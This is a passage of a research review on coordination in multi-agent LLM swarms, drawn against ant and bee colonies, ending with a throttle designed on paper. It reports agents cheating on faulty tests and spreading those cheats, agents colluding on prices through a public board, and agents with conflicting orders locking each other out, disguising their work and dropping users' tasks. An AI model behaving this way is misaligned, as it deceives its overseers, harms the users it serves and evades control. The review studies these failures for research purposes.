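| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes | About two thirds changed roads each day |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | Stayed fairly close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that others might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

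Tossing a coin would have given an average of 60.8 minutes, better than any of the four groups. Without a message, the agents behaved like the ants with identical thresholds in the earlier example, which all start work at once and then all stop. In one run, the two roads had 21 and 29 agents on the first day, 29 and 21 on the second, and 2 and 48 on the third.

The warning produced a different failure. Agents avoided the emptier road because they expected the others to move there. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few tried, and those that did usually went back the next day. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten of these runs to round 100, and the agents stayed stuck in every one. Ants get locked in to a trail because other ants have used it, whereas these agents got stuck because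 they all predicted the same thing about what the others would do.

People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 received either the travel times or the tip with the warning, and their trips averaged 62 minutes in both cases. Some people nearly always took the emptier road, others nearly always avoided it, and these habits tended to last throughout the game. Of 100 agents given the warning, also in groups of 20, 98 took the emptier road less than a tenth of the time. The variety among people probably helped them balance the roads, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect, and people also earned a bonus for short trips.

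In groups of 15 agents and five people, all of whom had the warning, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. A person who leaves a choice to a widely used agent could therefore end up worse off than someone who makes the choice themselves.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also tested agents competing for a limited resource and found that they coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs.

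### Eighty agents building one game

Agents that don't depend on one another's work can manage fairly well without a leader. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were in code that the separate agents weren't assigned. In the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the swarm was mostly useful for searching elsewhere. Its agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw.

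Building one program together is harder, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the main version of the code by opening pull requests, which somebody then had to merge. The 80-agent swarms opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

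| Model | Pull requests in large swarms | How agents divided the code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Merged a small share, which fell steeply as swarms grew | Often changed the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Merged most | Each agent mostly kept to files it had written itself |
| Sonnet 5 | Merged most | Shared more files than the other models |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged a high share of their changes. Someone monitoring only the share of merged changes couldn't tell these two patterns apart.

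Every swarm produced a poor game, with a baffling interface and a pace unsuited to people, even when its merge rate was high. The number of merged changes measures only activity, like the number of ants walking in a mill.

### Claiming tasks through files

Carlini's compiler project, from February 2026, had a much better measure of progress, because large collections of tests already existed to check whether a compiler correctly translates programs into instructions a computer can run. Sixteen agents running Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks with none in charge. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository software made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work and removed the file.

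These files are a simple kind of stigmergy, like the no-entry scent of Pharaoh's ants, except that the agent that leaves the mark can also remove it. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It can build the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. In a review published by Modular, the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

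The method worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 15 of them were adding nothing.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by changing the tests. In each new test, GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel, and the agents' compiler handled the remaining files, which were chosen at random. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve those files, so different agents found different bugs. Carlini didn't assign the bugs to anyone, but the project still depended on a person who noticed that the agents were stuck and knew how to redesign the work. Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

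Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI agents, had more trouble with a similar design. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes agents of equal status that claimed tasks in one shared file. Before claiming a task, an agent had to lock the file so that no other agent could change it. Agents held the lock too long, did not release it or failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

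A single lock can limit the output of a whole group. If each agent needs the lock for four minutes of every ten-minute round of work, the group can finish at most one round every four minutes. That is 2.5 times the output of a single agent, whether the group has five agents or 500. In Carlini's project, each task had its own file, so agents working on different tasks didn't have to wait for each other. This may be why file-based claims worked there, although the models and the projects also differed.

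Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had edited the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and work went on for long periods without progress. In the threshold model, the stimulus from an unfinished job grows until even a reluctant ant starts on it. Cursor's file had no similar way to make a hard task more attractive the longer it went undone.

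The company stopped giving the agents equal status. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks without coordinating with one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin writes that this solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of workers could then contribute to the same project, and over about a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

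This seems to contradict Anthropic's result in the game experiment, where the way the prompt organized the swarm made little difference. Some prompts made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, some prescribed types of team, and some just told the agents to form teams.

One possible reason is that Anthropic changed only what the agents read, whereas Cursor stopped its workers from negotiating over tasks and started each cycle afresh. Another is that all the games were bad, which would have made any benefit from a better hierarchy hard to see. Cursor's account also isn't a controlled comparison, because the company changed several things at once and reports its output only in broad terms.

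A prompt can be enough to organize agents when the work divides well. The Fermat team had a lead only because Martin and colleagues named one in the prompt, and its 1,000 agents had 60 definite statements to prove and a program to check every step. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found that a leader and clear priorities helped agents share a computing budget on behalf of different users. For group food orders, they tried a simpler rule that no agent could place the order until it had read its messages, and this rescued more failures than rerunning them did.

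### A shortcut that recruits imitators

Agents can also recruit each other through the code they leave behind. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that made the faulty test pass.

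When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents. Each team shared a record of the code that each agent had submitted in the previous round, labelled to show whether it had passed the tests and been accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat works like an ant's scent trail. When one agent finds a way past the test, its code stays in the record, labeled as successful. Each agent that follows adds another accepted cheat, which is positive feedback. The agents don't have to talk to each other or even copy the code. Vaid checked one experiment for copying and found that every cheating agent had written its own version.

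The gap between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect. The records filled up as the teams worked, so a cheat was more likely to appear on problems where agents tended to cheat anyway. The effect was still large in a later experiment, in which Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each record contained. One cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and three cheats raised it to 100% and 94%.

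The 44% seems to come mostly from one sentence, which told agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents read this sentence while working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they had an empty team record and no such sentence.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from using it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat, unlike an ant's no-entry scent, still shows agents a way to pass the test, and no honest solution passed it. Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to delete rejected cheats from the record, which would be like letting an ant trail evaporate.

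Warnings helped more if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Repeated warnings also worked better than single ones, as with honeybee stop signals. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

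Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

About 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it can't have started all of the cheating. Seeing honest agents fail may have prompted some of the others. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The problem also mattered a great deal, because no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem.

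### Matching prices without talking

Traces can coordinate agents that are supposed to compete. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

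A public board makes undercutting less attractive to sellers that expect the others to match a price cut. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for an item, charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 125 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 takes every customer and earns 499 a round, but only until the others read the board and match it. All four then earn slightly less than before.

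Equal prices can result from collusion or from fierce competition, but competition would bring them close to cost. A monitor therefore needs to check how far prices are above cost. Reading messages wouldn't help here, because the agents sent none.

Similarity can also make cooperation collapse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy in this game and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward.

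### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested agents that couldn't all succeed, unlike in the pricing game, where the agents could all profit together. It gave three copies of one model four hours to rewrite the same server software and told each copy to translate it into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model.

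Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own work. No one had told them to do this, and each was trying to finish an ordinary task.

Some runs ended when one agent shut out the rest, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realized they had conflicting instructions and agreed to stop, often apologizing and asking for a person to decide. Mythos 5 reached such a truce in 98% of its runs, and Sonnet 5 had the next highest share. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

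The 98% includes Mythos 5 runs in which one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this and made peace. The stronger models could also take forceful action faster, so an overseer who waited for a truce might be too late to prevent damage.

A truce doesn't guarantee that users get what they asked for, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program, and the losers dropped their users' tasks. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Honeybee scouts for rival nest sites also suppress each other, but the whole swarm then moves to the winning site, whereas two of the three users here would end up with software in a language they hadn't chosen.

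### What ants have that these agents lack

Ants differ in how strongly they respond to a stimulus, and copies of one model mostly don't. Ezaki and colleagues' traffic game suggests that engineers can make up for some of this with messages. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when all of them received yesterday's travel times and 95 when all of them received the tip and warning. When only five received the warning, it took 65. About 70% of agents with only the travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those with the warning. If a share w of the agents gets the warning, the share that chooses the emptier road is roughly

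0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.04 × w

This equals one half when w is about 30%. The two groups then offset each other, although neither behaves sensibly by itself.

Telling agents to vary their own choices may not work. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side won. In one version, each agent received a private random number it could use to break away from the crowd. Few choices followed the number, and providing it didn't restore the stronger model's advantage. Engineers who want randomness should probably put it in the software around the model, as HiveMind does by adding a random delay before a retry.

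Unlike harvester ants, the agents also don't wait by default. Carlini's agents ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended. Martin notes that in the Fermat run, the harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. Both designs make sense for a project that somebody wants finished, but slowing such a group requires a signal that reaches every member.

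Finally, a harvester ant loses water on each attempt to find food, while an agent lost nothing by sending a request to Anthropic's queue. Carlini's sessions cost about $10 each, but Carlini paid for them, and the price didn't affect whether the next one started. A rule can impose a delay instead. If an agent had to wait one second after its first refusal, two after the second, four after the third and so on, it would send 12 requests in an hour of refusals, compared with 108,000 at 30 a second.

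Experiments support only the lack of variety as a cause of overload in LLM agents. Anthropic didn't run the queue with a charge for each request or with agents that waited by default, so the argument that those two features matter is still an analogy from ants.

### How much newer models help

Some of these failures have become rarer. Sonnet 5 can share files without accumulating unmerged changes, and Mythos 5 nearly always reaches a truce. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the shortcut. In all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

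However, copying may depend on the setting as well as the model. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In their *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), cheats spread more when they looked like reusable testing code than when they were a bare command to exit. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (2026), Mawer planted an approved cheat in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat, so it remained for the next agent, which might use a model more likely to copy it.

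Newer models have also become better at pooling information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so even the best groups were less accurate when the information was divided.

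Similarity among agents is harder to fix. When Ezaki and colleagues turned on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini, the agents no longer got stuck on one road after receiving the warning, and the average trip fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck in all ten runs at the default reasoning setting, even when they received only the tip. They reasoned about what the others would do and all reached the same conclusion.

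A better model can even lose its advantage as more agents use it. Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model of their game. Suppose each weaker agent leans slightly towards one side, which it picks with probability ½ + ε. A stronger agent notices the lean and picks the other side with probability q. The stronger agents win until there are enough of them to make their own side the crowded one, which happens when their share of the group reaches

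f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε at 0.1 and q at 0.8, this is 25%. A more reliable model has a higher q, which lowers the limit.

In a pilot with 11 agents, a single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than the ten running the smaller Flash-Lite. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage disappeared, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the others. The pilot was small and tested only one pair of models. If the pattern holds more widely, upgrading every agent in a swarm to the same better model could make crowding worse.

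## Colony rules tried in artificial swarms

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had no rule for holding back. In other experiments, researchers have given artificial agents rules like those of ants and bees. Such a rule coordinates a group if it changes where members go or which of them does what. It regulates the group if it changes how much the members do in total, as when a harvester ant colony sends out fewer foragers on a dry day. A rule that only coordinates can't serve as a throttle, because it leaves the total amount of activity unchanged.

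### One rule for every agent

In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to serve as every agent in a swarm, using identical copies with identical instructions. In each round, an agent sees its task, its own data, a suggested next move, the claim it currently supports, roughly how much of its budget is left, and short notes from its direct neighbours. It can't see how many agents there are, who they are, or what more distant agents are doing.

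A note contains a claim, scores for how new the claim is and how much evidence supports or contradicts it, and a lifetime of up to eight steps. When an agent passes on a neighbour's note, it can't raise the scores, and the note's lifetime drops by at least one step. A claim therefore disappears unless an agent finds fresh evidence for it, much as a scent trail fades when ants stop using it.

The agent replies with a move, any notes to send, and a choice of which claim to support. The training examples came from a larger model, GPT-4o, which chose replies in 6,912 situations given only what a single agent would see.

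Zou and colleagues cite the research on honeybee stop signals, but the link is loose. Their agents can send a "challenge", which tells neighbours that evidence contradicts a claim. An agent that drops a challenged claim goes on working towards a new one, whereas a stop signal makes a bee less likely to go on recruiting.

In one set of 30 tasks, each agent held part of the information the group needed and could exchange notes with a few neighbours for nine rounds. The table gives the percentage of successes.

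| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.7 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Hand-written rule with fading signals | 77.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| Model trained on GPT-4o's work, with ordinary messages | 79.0 | 69.0 | 43.7 |
| Waggle | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 |

The hand-written rule did nearly as well as the trained models in small groups, but its performance collapsed in large ones, so a trial with 16 agents would have given little warning. Waggle's success rate also fell as the group grew, from 77% with 16 agents to 17% with 64 on the hardest third of the tasks. Its overall rate with 64 agents depended on the test cases, and reached 68.5% on another set. On that set, it fell to 56.8% with 128 agents.

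In a second set of tasks, agents moved around a grid and saw only the 25 squares nearest to them. Waggle scored highest in eight of nine comparisons on chasing a target, foraging and acting in unison, though some of its leads were tiny.

Zou and colleagues also prove a limit on swarms of identical agents. Without randomness, two agents that start in perfectly matching positions will always act alike, so if they face each other, they can never agree on which should lead. Giving each agent a private random number raised Waggle's score for choosing a leader from 0.50 to 0.80. The agents in *Crowded at the Frontier* mostly ignored a similar number, but in the Waggle test the task description told agents that smaller numbers could break ties.

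Waggle coordinates its agents but hardly regulates them. With 64 agents and nine rounds, it averaged 577 model calls, about the same as the 576 needed for one call per agent per round. An agent that waits still uses a call to decide to do so. Messages per agent fell only from nine to about eight.

### Challenges and expiry dates

Zou and colleagues also let swarms settle on a claim and then introduced evidence against it. In 36 of 40 runs, the agents replaced the old claim with one that the new evidence supported. When the experimenters stopped notes from fading, the agents still did so in 33 of 40 runs, but took about four rounds longer.

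Fading therefore sped up the change but wasn't essential to it, as in Grüter and colleagues' simulated ants. There is now some direct evidence that expiry dates help LLM agents too, at least when the agents can also reject old information in another way.

When Zou and colleagues removed the handling of conflicting evidence, no run recovered. This result is weaker than it looks, because they counted a run as recovered only if conflicting evidence had reopened the old claim, which was impossible without that mechanism.

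The agents were also poor judges of when to challenge. In ten runs of the chasing task with eight agents, the model tried to send 170 challenges, and the surrounding software blocked 118 for lack of local evidence. If engineers gave agents a stop signal without a similar check, most of the signals might be unfounded.

A different check was easier to fool. On the grid, the software treated a claim as ready for adoption only if at least two neighbours had passed it on, but it did not check whether those neighbours had heard it from the same agent, so one observation could be counted twice. Zou and colleagues assume that agents are honest and warn that the system has no complete defence against malicious messages.

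### A few agents that lay more scent

The closest test of steering a swarm from within uses simulated ants. Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, put 300 of them on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. At every step, each ant moves to a neighbouring square and lays 0.01 units of scent there, and 1.5% of all scent evaporates. The chance that an ant picks a particular square is proportional to

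w × (1 + σ / (1 + δσ))^β

- σ is the amount of scent on that square.
- δ sets how dull the ants' sense of smell is. The larger it is, the less a strong scent attracts them.
- β sets how reliably they follow scent. A small β makes their movements more random.
- w favours walking straight on. It is 1 for the square ahead and 1/50 for turning back.

Suppose δ is 0.3 and β is 4.5. A square with 0.2 units of scent, about the average when only ants are present, attracts an ant twice as strongly as a clean one. A square with one unit attracts it 13 times as strongly. At these settings, the ants don't lay enough scent to organize themselves, so they wander at random.

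Pitteri and colleagues then added 30 controlling agents, which were small neural networks rather than LLMs. A controller sees the scent, ants and other controllers within four squares, and it can influence the ants only by choosing where to walk. It lays one unit of scent per step, a hundred times as much as an ant, and the ants can't tell its scent from their own. Training rewarded controllers for thin trails with many ants on them.

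The ants formed trails or clusters in 13 of the 42 combinations of δ and β without controllers, and in 28 with them. To find out whether the extra scent alone was responsible, the experimenters replaced the controllers with 30 ants that laid as much scent but walked like ordinary ants. These produced dense clumps instead of trails, so the controllers' choice of path mattered.

Pitteri and colleagues also varied the number of controllers, which they had trained at the settings in the example above. The middle columns of the table follow from the amounts of scent that ants and controllers lay.

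| Controllers added to 300 ants | Share of the swarm | Share of new scent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 63% | Trails too weak to last |
| 10 | 3.2% | 77% | Borderline |
| 15 | 4.8% | 83% | Trails on average |
| 30 | 9.1% | 91% | Trails on average |

One controller for every 20 ants was therefore enough, and using 60 controllers instead of 30 brought no significant improvement. But those 15 controllers laid five sixths of the scent. A company whose own agents made up 5% of a swarm would probably have much less influence if their messages counted no more than other agents' messages.

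Each trained controller acts only on what it can see, but the training was central. All 30 controllers sent their experience to one learner, which updated a shared set of rules and sent it back. This gave the learner 30 examples from every step. When agents learn separately, each has less experience to learn from and must adapt to others whose behaviour also keeps changing, so learning can be slow or never settle. Each controller's reward depended only on its own surroundings, because a shared reward would also have credited controllers that had contributed nothing.

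Central training doesn't guarantee a good result. Of ten separate training runs across the full range of settings, seven produced controllers that worked about equally well, two produced ones that sometimes failed, and one produced ones that formed no trails. An overseer would need to test such agents before releasing them.

The controllers also don't regulate activity. Every simulated ant moves at every step with or without controllers, so the controllers change only where the ants go. They create order by strengthening positive feedback, and Pitteri and colleagues did not test whether they could break up a trail. When the ants had a weak sense of smell and moved very randomly, many didn't follow the clear trails the controllers laid. AI agents that ignore messages would be similarly hard to steer with them.

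An intruder could use the same method. The ants follow a controller's scent because they don't check where it came from, just as *Myrmica* workers feed a caterpillar that smells like their larvae.

### Robots that consult a language model

Adding language models to an existing swarm algorithm can improve its decisions. Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Foraging*, began with an algorithm modelled on seed-harvesting ants. Robots search an arena for objects and carry them to a collection zone in the middle. A robot can return to the place of its last find or post the location as a virtual scent mark for others. In the original version, seven adjustable numbers govern the robots' behaviour. The new version asks GPT-5 mini what to do at three points:

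- After delivering an object, the robot can return to its last find, follow a scent mark or search somewhere new.
- After coming back empty-handed, it has the same three options.
- After searching for 60 seconds without success, and every 30 seconds from then on, it can continue or go back.

Each robot queries its own copy of the model and doesn't share the conversation with other robots. But a server at the collection zone stores the scent marks, so the system has a central part that an ant colony lacks.

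Li and colleagues ran ten 20-minute simulations in each of 36 settings, with four to ten robots. Across all settings, the language model version collected an average of 70% more objects than the original algorithm. Its advantage was 142% when the objects lay in equal clusters and 19% when they were scattered at random. It collected more objects in 33 settings and up to 7% fewer in the other three, which all had randomly scattered objects in the largest arena.

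Much of the 70% improvement may reflect the choice of baseline. Li and colleagues tuned the original algorithm for only one setting, which took 600 hours, and they estimate that tuning it for all 36 would take 21,600. The language model also beat the baseline in the setting it was tuned for, but there the model could let a robot that had come back empty-handed return to its last find, which the original algorithm doesn't allow. Li and colleagues did not test a simple rule with that option, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model's judgement.

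Each call to the model took 6.6 seconds on average, long enough for a robot to drive two metres. Each robot made about 21 calls per simulation and would have lost almost 12% of its time if it had stood still during every call. Li and colleagues expect the delay to be a serious constraint for real robots and for robots that need to make decisions more often.

The choice to continue or go back is the closest this system comes to regulation. A robot that gives up is like a harvester ant returning without a seed, but the robot must leave again because waiting is not one of its three options. The number of robots at work therefore stays the same however little they find. If a robot could stay at the collection zone until another one delivered something, the algorithm would throttle the swarm's activity much as harvester ants throttle theirs.

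### The cost of replacing a simple rule

*LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025), an early comparison, shows how wasteful a language model can be when a simple rule would do. It compared two classic swarm programs with versions in which a GPT model carried out each rule. The first program simulates flocking birds that keep apart, stay near the group and match one another's direction.

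With only three birds and five steps, 30 trials took 3.5 seconds with ordinary code and 1,054 seconds with the language model, about 300 times as long. The birds controlled by the language model also stayed together less well. Rahman and colleagues did not measure the monetary cost, but it can be roughly gauged from the number of calls. Each bird needs three calls per step, so a flock of 300 would need 900,000 calls for 1,000 steps.

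In the second program, simulated ants choose between a short path and a long one. Over 18 steps, the language model chose the short path every time in the final phase, compared with 73% of the time for ordinary code. But the language model's prompt told it which step it had reached and instructed it to explore early and commit later. With an earlier prompt that lacked this information, it didn't explore at all. Ordinary code reached 98% after about 200 steps. It ran 30 trials of 500 steps in about 10 seconds, while the language model took 1,618 seconds to run 30 trials of 18 steps.

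Faster models will narrow the gap, but a call to a language model will still take more computation than a line of arithmetic. A throttle that only counts recent successes and compares them with a limit would use less computation and be more predictable as ordinary code.

### No trial of agents that throttle themselves

A search of research preprints posted since mid-2025 found no trial in which LLM agents throttle their own work through local negative feedback. A company may have run such a trial and published the result elsewhere or not at all.

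In the closest experiment, from *CCA Reimagined*, language models regulated how fast computers sent data over an emulated network, rather than how much work the models themselves did. The models shared capacity fairly with one another but lost it to conventional senders that increased their traffic more aggressively. Agents that restrain their own work could be at a similar disadvantage in a swarm where others do not. In the experiment, models that reconsidered sending speeds in response to delays were too cautious. Acknowledgments worked better as a trigger but needed a carefully chosen threshold.

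*BeLLMan* (2025) describes a server that signals to the applications using it when it is under load. In first tests, this limited delays but modestly reduced output quality. The signal comes from the shared resource itself, as it does for an ant that finds no room at a feeder, but it depends on a central server. The methods of Agyemang and colleagues and of *CONCUR* also slow agents from outside.

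Other work borrows the fading of scent without using it to limit activity. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), fading signals guide agents improving a shared piece of work. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) considers agents that coordinate through a blockchain, a shared record whose entries don't fade. An expired task still labeled "open" can attract wasted work indefinitely, so the paper recommends a deadline or a reward that shrinks over time.

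A shrinking reward would reduce activity around stale tasks, but it could also discourage agents from hard tasks that nobody has finished. Cursor's agents already avoided such tasks. It might be safer to set a deadline after which someone has to review the task.

### From simulations to deployed agents

Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) write in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* that a basic difficulty in designing any swarm is that an engineer wants a particular behaviour from the group but can program only its members. Simulations help show what a rule does to the group, but they can't cover everything the swarm will meet after deployment.

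These simulations also leave out the behaviour that would most worry an overseer, which is an agent getting around a rule that tells it to wait. Zou and colleagues' agents and Li and colleagues' robots could choose only from a list of permitted actions, and software rejected anything else. An agent that can run commands on a computer has many more options, including ways around such a rule, so we can't tell from these experiments how often a deployed agent would obey it.

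No agent in these trials could copy itself. A throttle that works for a fixed group might fail in a swarm that doubles every few minutes. The agents in each group also shared a goal, unlike Anthropic's three agents, which had conflicting orders.

The groups were also small. The largest swarm of LLM agents had 128 members, compared with about 10,000 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Some effects may appear only above a certain group size, as the trails of Pharaoh's ants do.

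Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a swarm failed to recover from bad information in one run out of a hundred, there would be a 67% chance of never seeing that failure in the 40 runs of Zou and colleagues' test.

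## A throttle and a monitor for an agent swarm, and the objections

There is no published trial of LLM agents that throttle their own work, so the example below works through a throttle on paper. It uses the harvester ant rule because the rule has few parts and biologists have compared it with real colonies. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the example on a swarm.

### The harvester rule with agents in place of ants

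Imagine a swarm in which each agent starts, attempts one job on a shared service and then stops. A small program, the launcher, sets how often new agents start. It follows the rule of Prabhakar and colleagues without decay, as in their own simulations:

α(n) = max( α(n−1) − q·D(n−1) + c·A(n), floor )

Here α is the start rate in agents per second, D counts the agents that start, and A counts the jobs that something other than the agent has newly confirmed as done. As before, each start lowers the rate by q and each confirmed job raises it by c.

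Suppose a share p of starts ends in a confirmed success. Each start takes q off the rate and later adds c·p to it on average, so the swarm grows only if

p > q/c

With q at 0.05, as in the ant simulations, and c at 0.0625, the cut-off is 80%. Each confirmed success allows c/q, or 1.25, new starts, so a swarm that succeeds less than 80% of the time uses starts faster than its successes replace them.

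| Share of starts that succeed | Change in start rate per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1.25% | Doubles in 56 seconds |
| 90% | +0.63% | Doubles in 111 seconds |
| 80% | 0 | Stays the same |
| 50% | −1.88% | Halves in 37 seconds |
| 0% | −5% | Halves in 14 seconds |

The start rate levels off once the service is full. If the service can complete ten jobs a second, successes add 0.625 to the rate each second, and starts subtract 0.05 times the rate. The two balance at 12.5 starts a second, where 80% succeed. If the service slows to five jobs a second, the rate settles at 6.25, so the launcher adjusts without needing the service's capacity as an input.

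The launcher makes 2.5 more starts a second than the service can handle so that it can detect when more capacity becomes free. These extra starts add up to 9,000 failures an hour, which do little harm if the service refuses them at once. If the service queues them instead, successes still arrive at ten a second, so the launcher doesn't slow down and the queue grows by 9,000 jobs an hour. This throttle therefore works only with a service that refuses work it can't do.

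Refusing jobs also uses processing power. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, warns that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processing power on rejections. A higher cut-off would reduce the surplus. With c at 0.0525, the cut-off is about 95% and the surplus is only half a job a second, but a swarm that always succeeds then needs more than four and a half minutes to double.

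Google's own remedy resembles the ants' rule. Each client program counts the requests it has tried to make in the past two minutes and the requests the server has accepted. Normally the two counts are equal. When the server rejects a significant portion, the client caps its own traffic, and any request above the cap fails before it reaches the network. Engineers already slow programs down this way, but nobody has shown how well it works on agents that can look for a way around it.

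The rule also works with many launchers. If a hundred companies each ran one, their combined start rate would follow the same equation, because the rates add up. The floors add up too. A floor of 0.01 starts a second is harmless in one launcher, but 10,000 launchers would start 100 agents a second even if nothing ever succeeded, ten times what this service can handle. An ant colony has one floor for the whole nest, but a swarm would need a floor set by the service, or a time-out after which launchers stop completely, as in *A feedback control principle common to several biological and engineered systems*. After a time-out, someone would have to restart the swarm.

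### Late returns

Real agents take minutes or hours to finish a job, which slows growth but doesn't change the cut-off, because each start still subtracts q and each success still adds c. If every job takes five minutes and succeeds, the swarm doubles in about 17 minutes instead of 56 seconds. Starting from a floor of 0.01, it would need nearly three hours to reach the service's capacity. Raising c would speed this up, but it would also lower the cut-off.

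Slow checking is more dangerous than slow work. Suppose every job starts to fail at noon, but the checker takes v seconds to judge a finished job. Successes from before noon keep arriving for v seconds, so the launcher keeps starting 12.5 agents a second, and only then winds down. The number of agents that start after the fault is

12.5 × (v + 1/q)

This is 250 starts with instant checks, 4,000 with a five-minute delay, and 45,250 with a one-hour delay. Winding down accounts for only 250 starts in each case, so a faster checker would help much more than a larger q.

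The launcher can also slow down when jobs are still succeeding. Suppose jobs begin to take ten minutes instead of five. Five minutes after the change, successes stop arriving, because the newer jobs need another five minutes. The start rate then drops to the floor in a little over two minutes. The rate recovers when the longer jobs finish, but few agents started during the gap, so a second gap follows ten minutes after the first. The launcher could avoid this by deducting q when a job ends or misses a deadline, instead of when it starts, but it would then keep sending agents to a broken service until the first deadlines passed.

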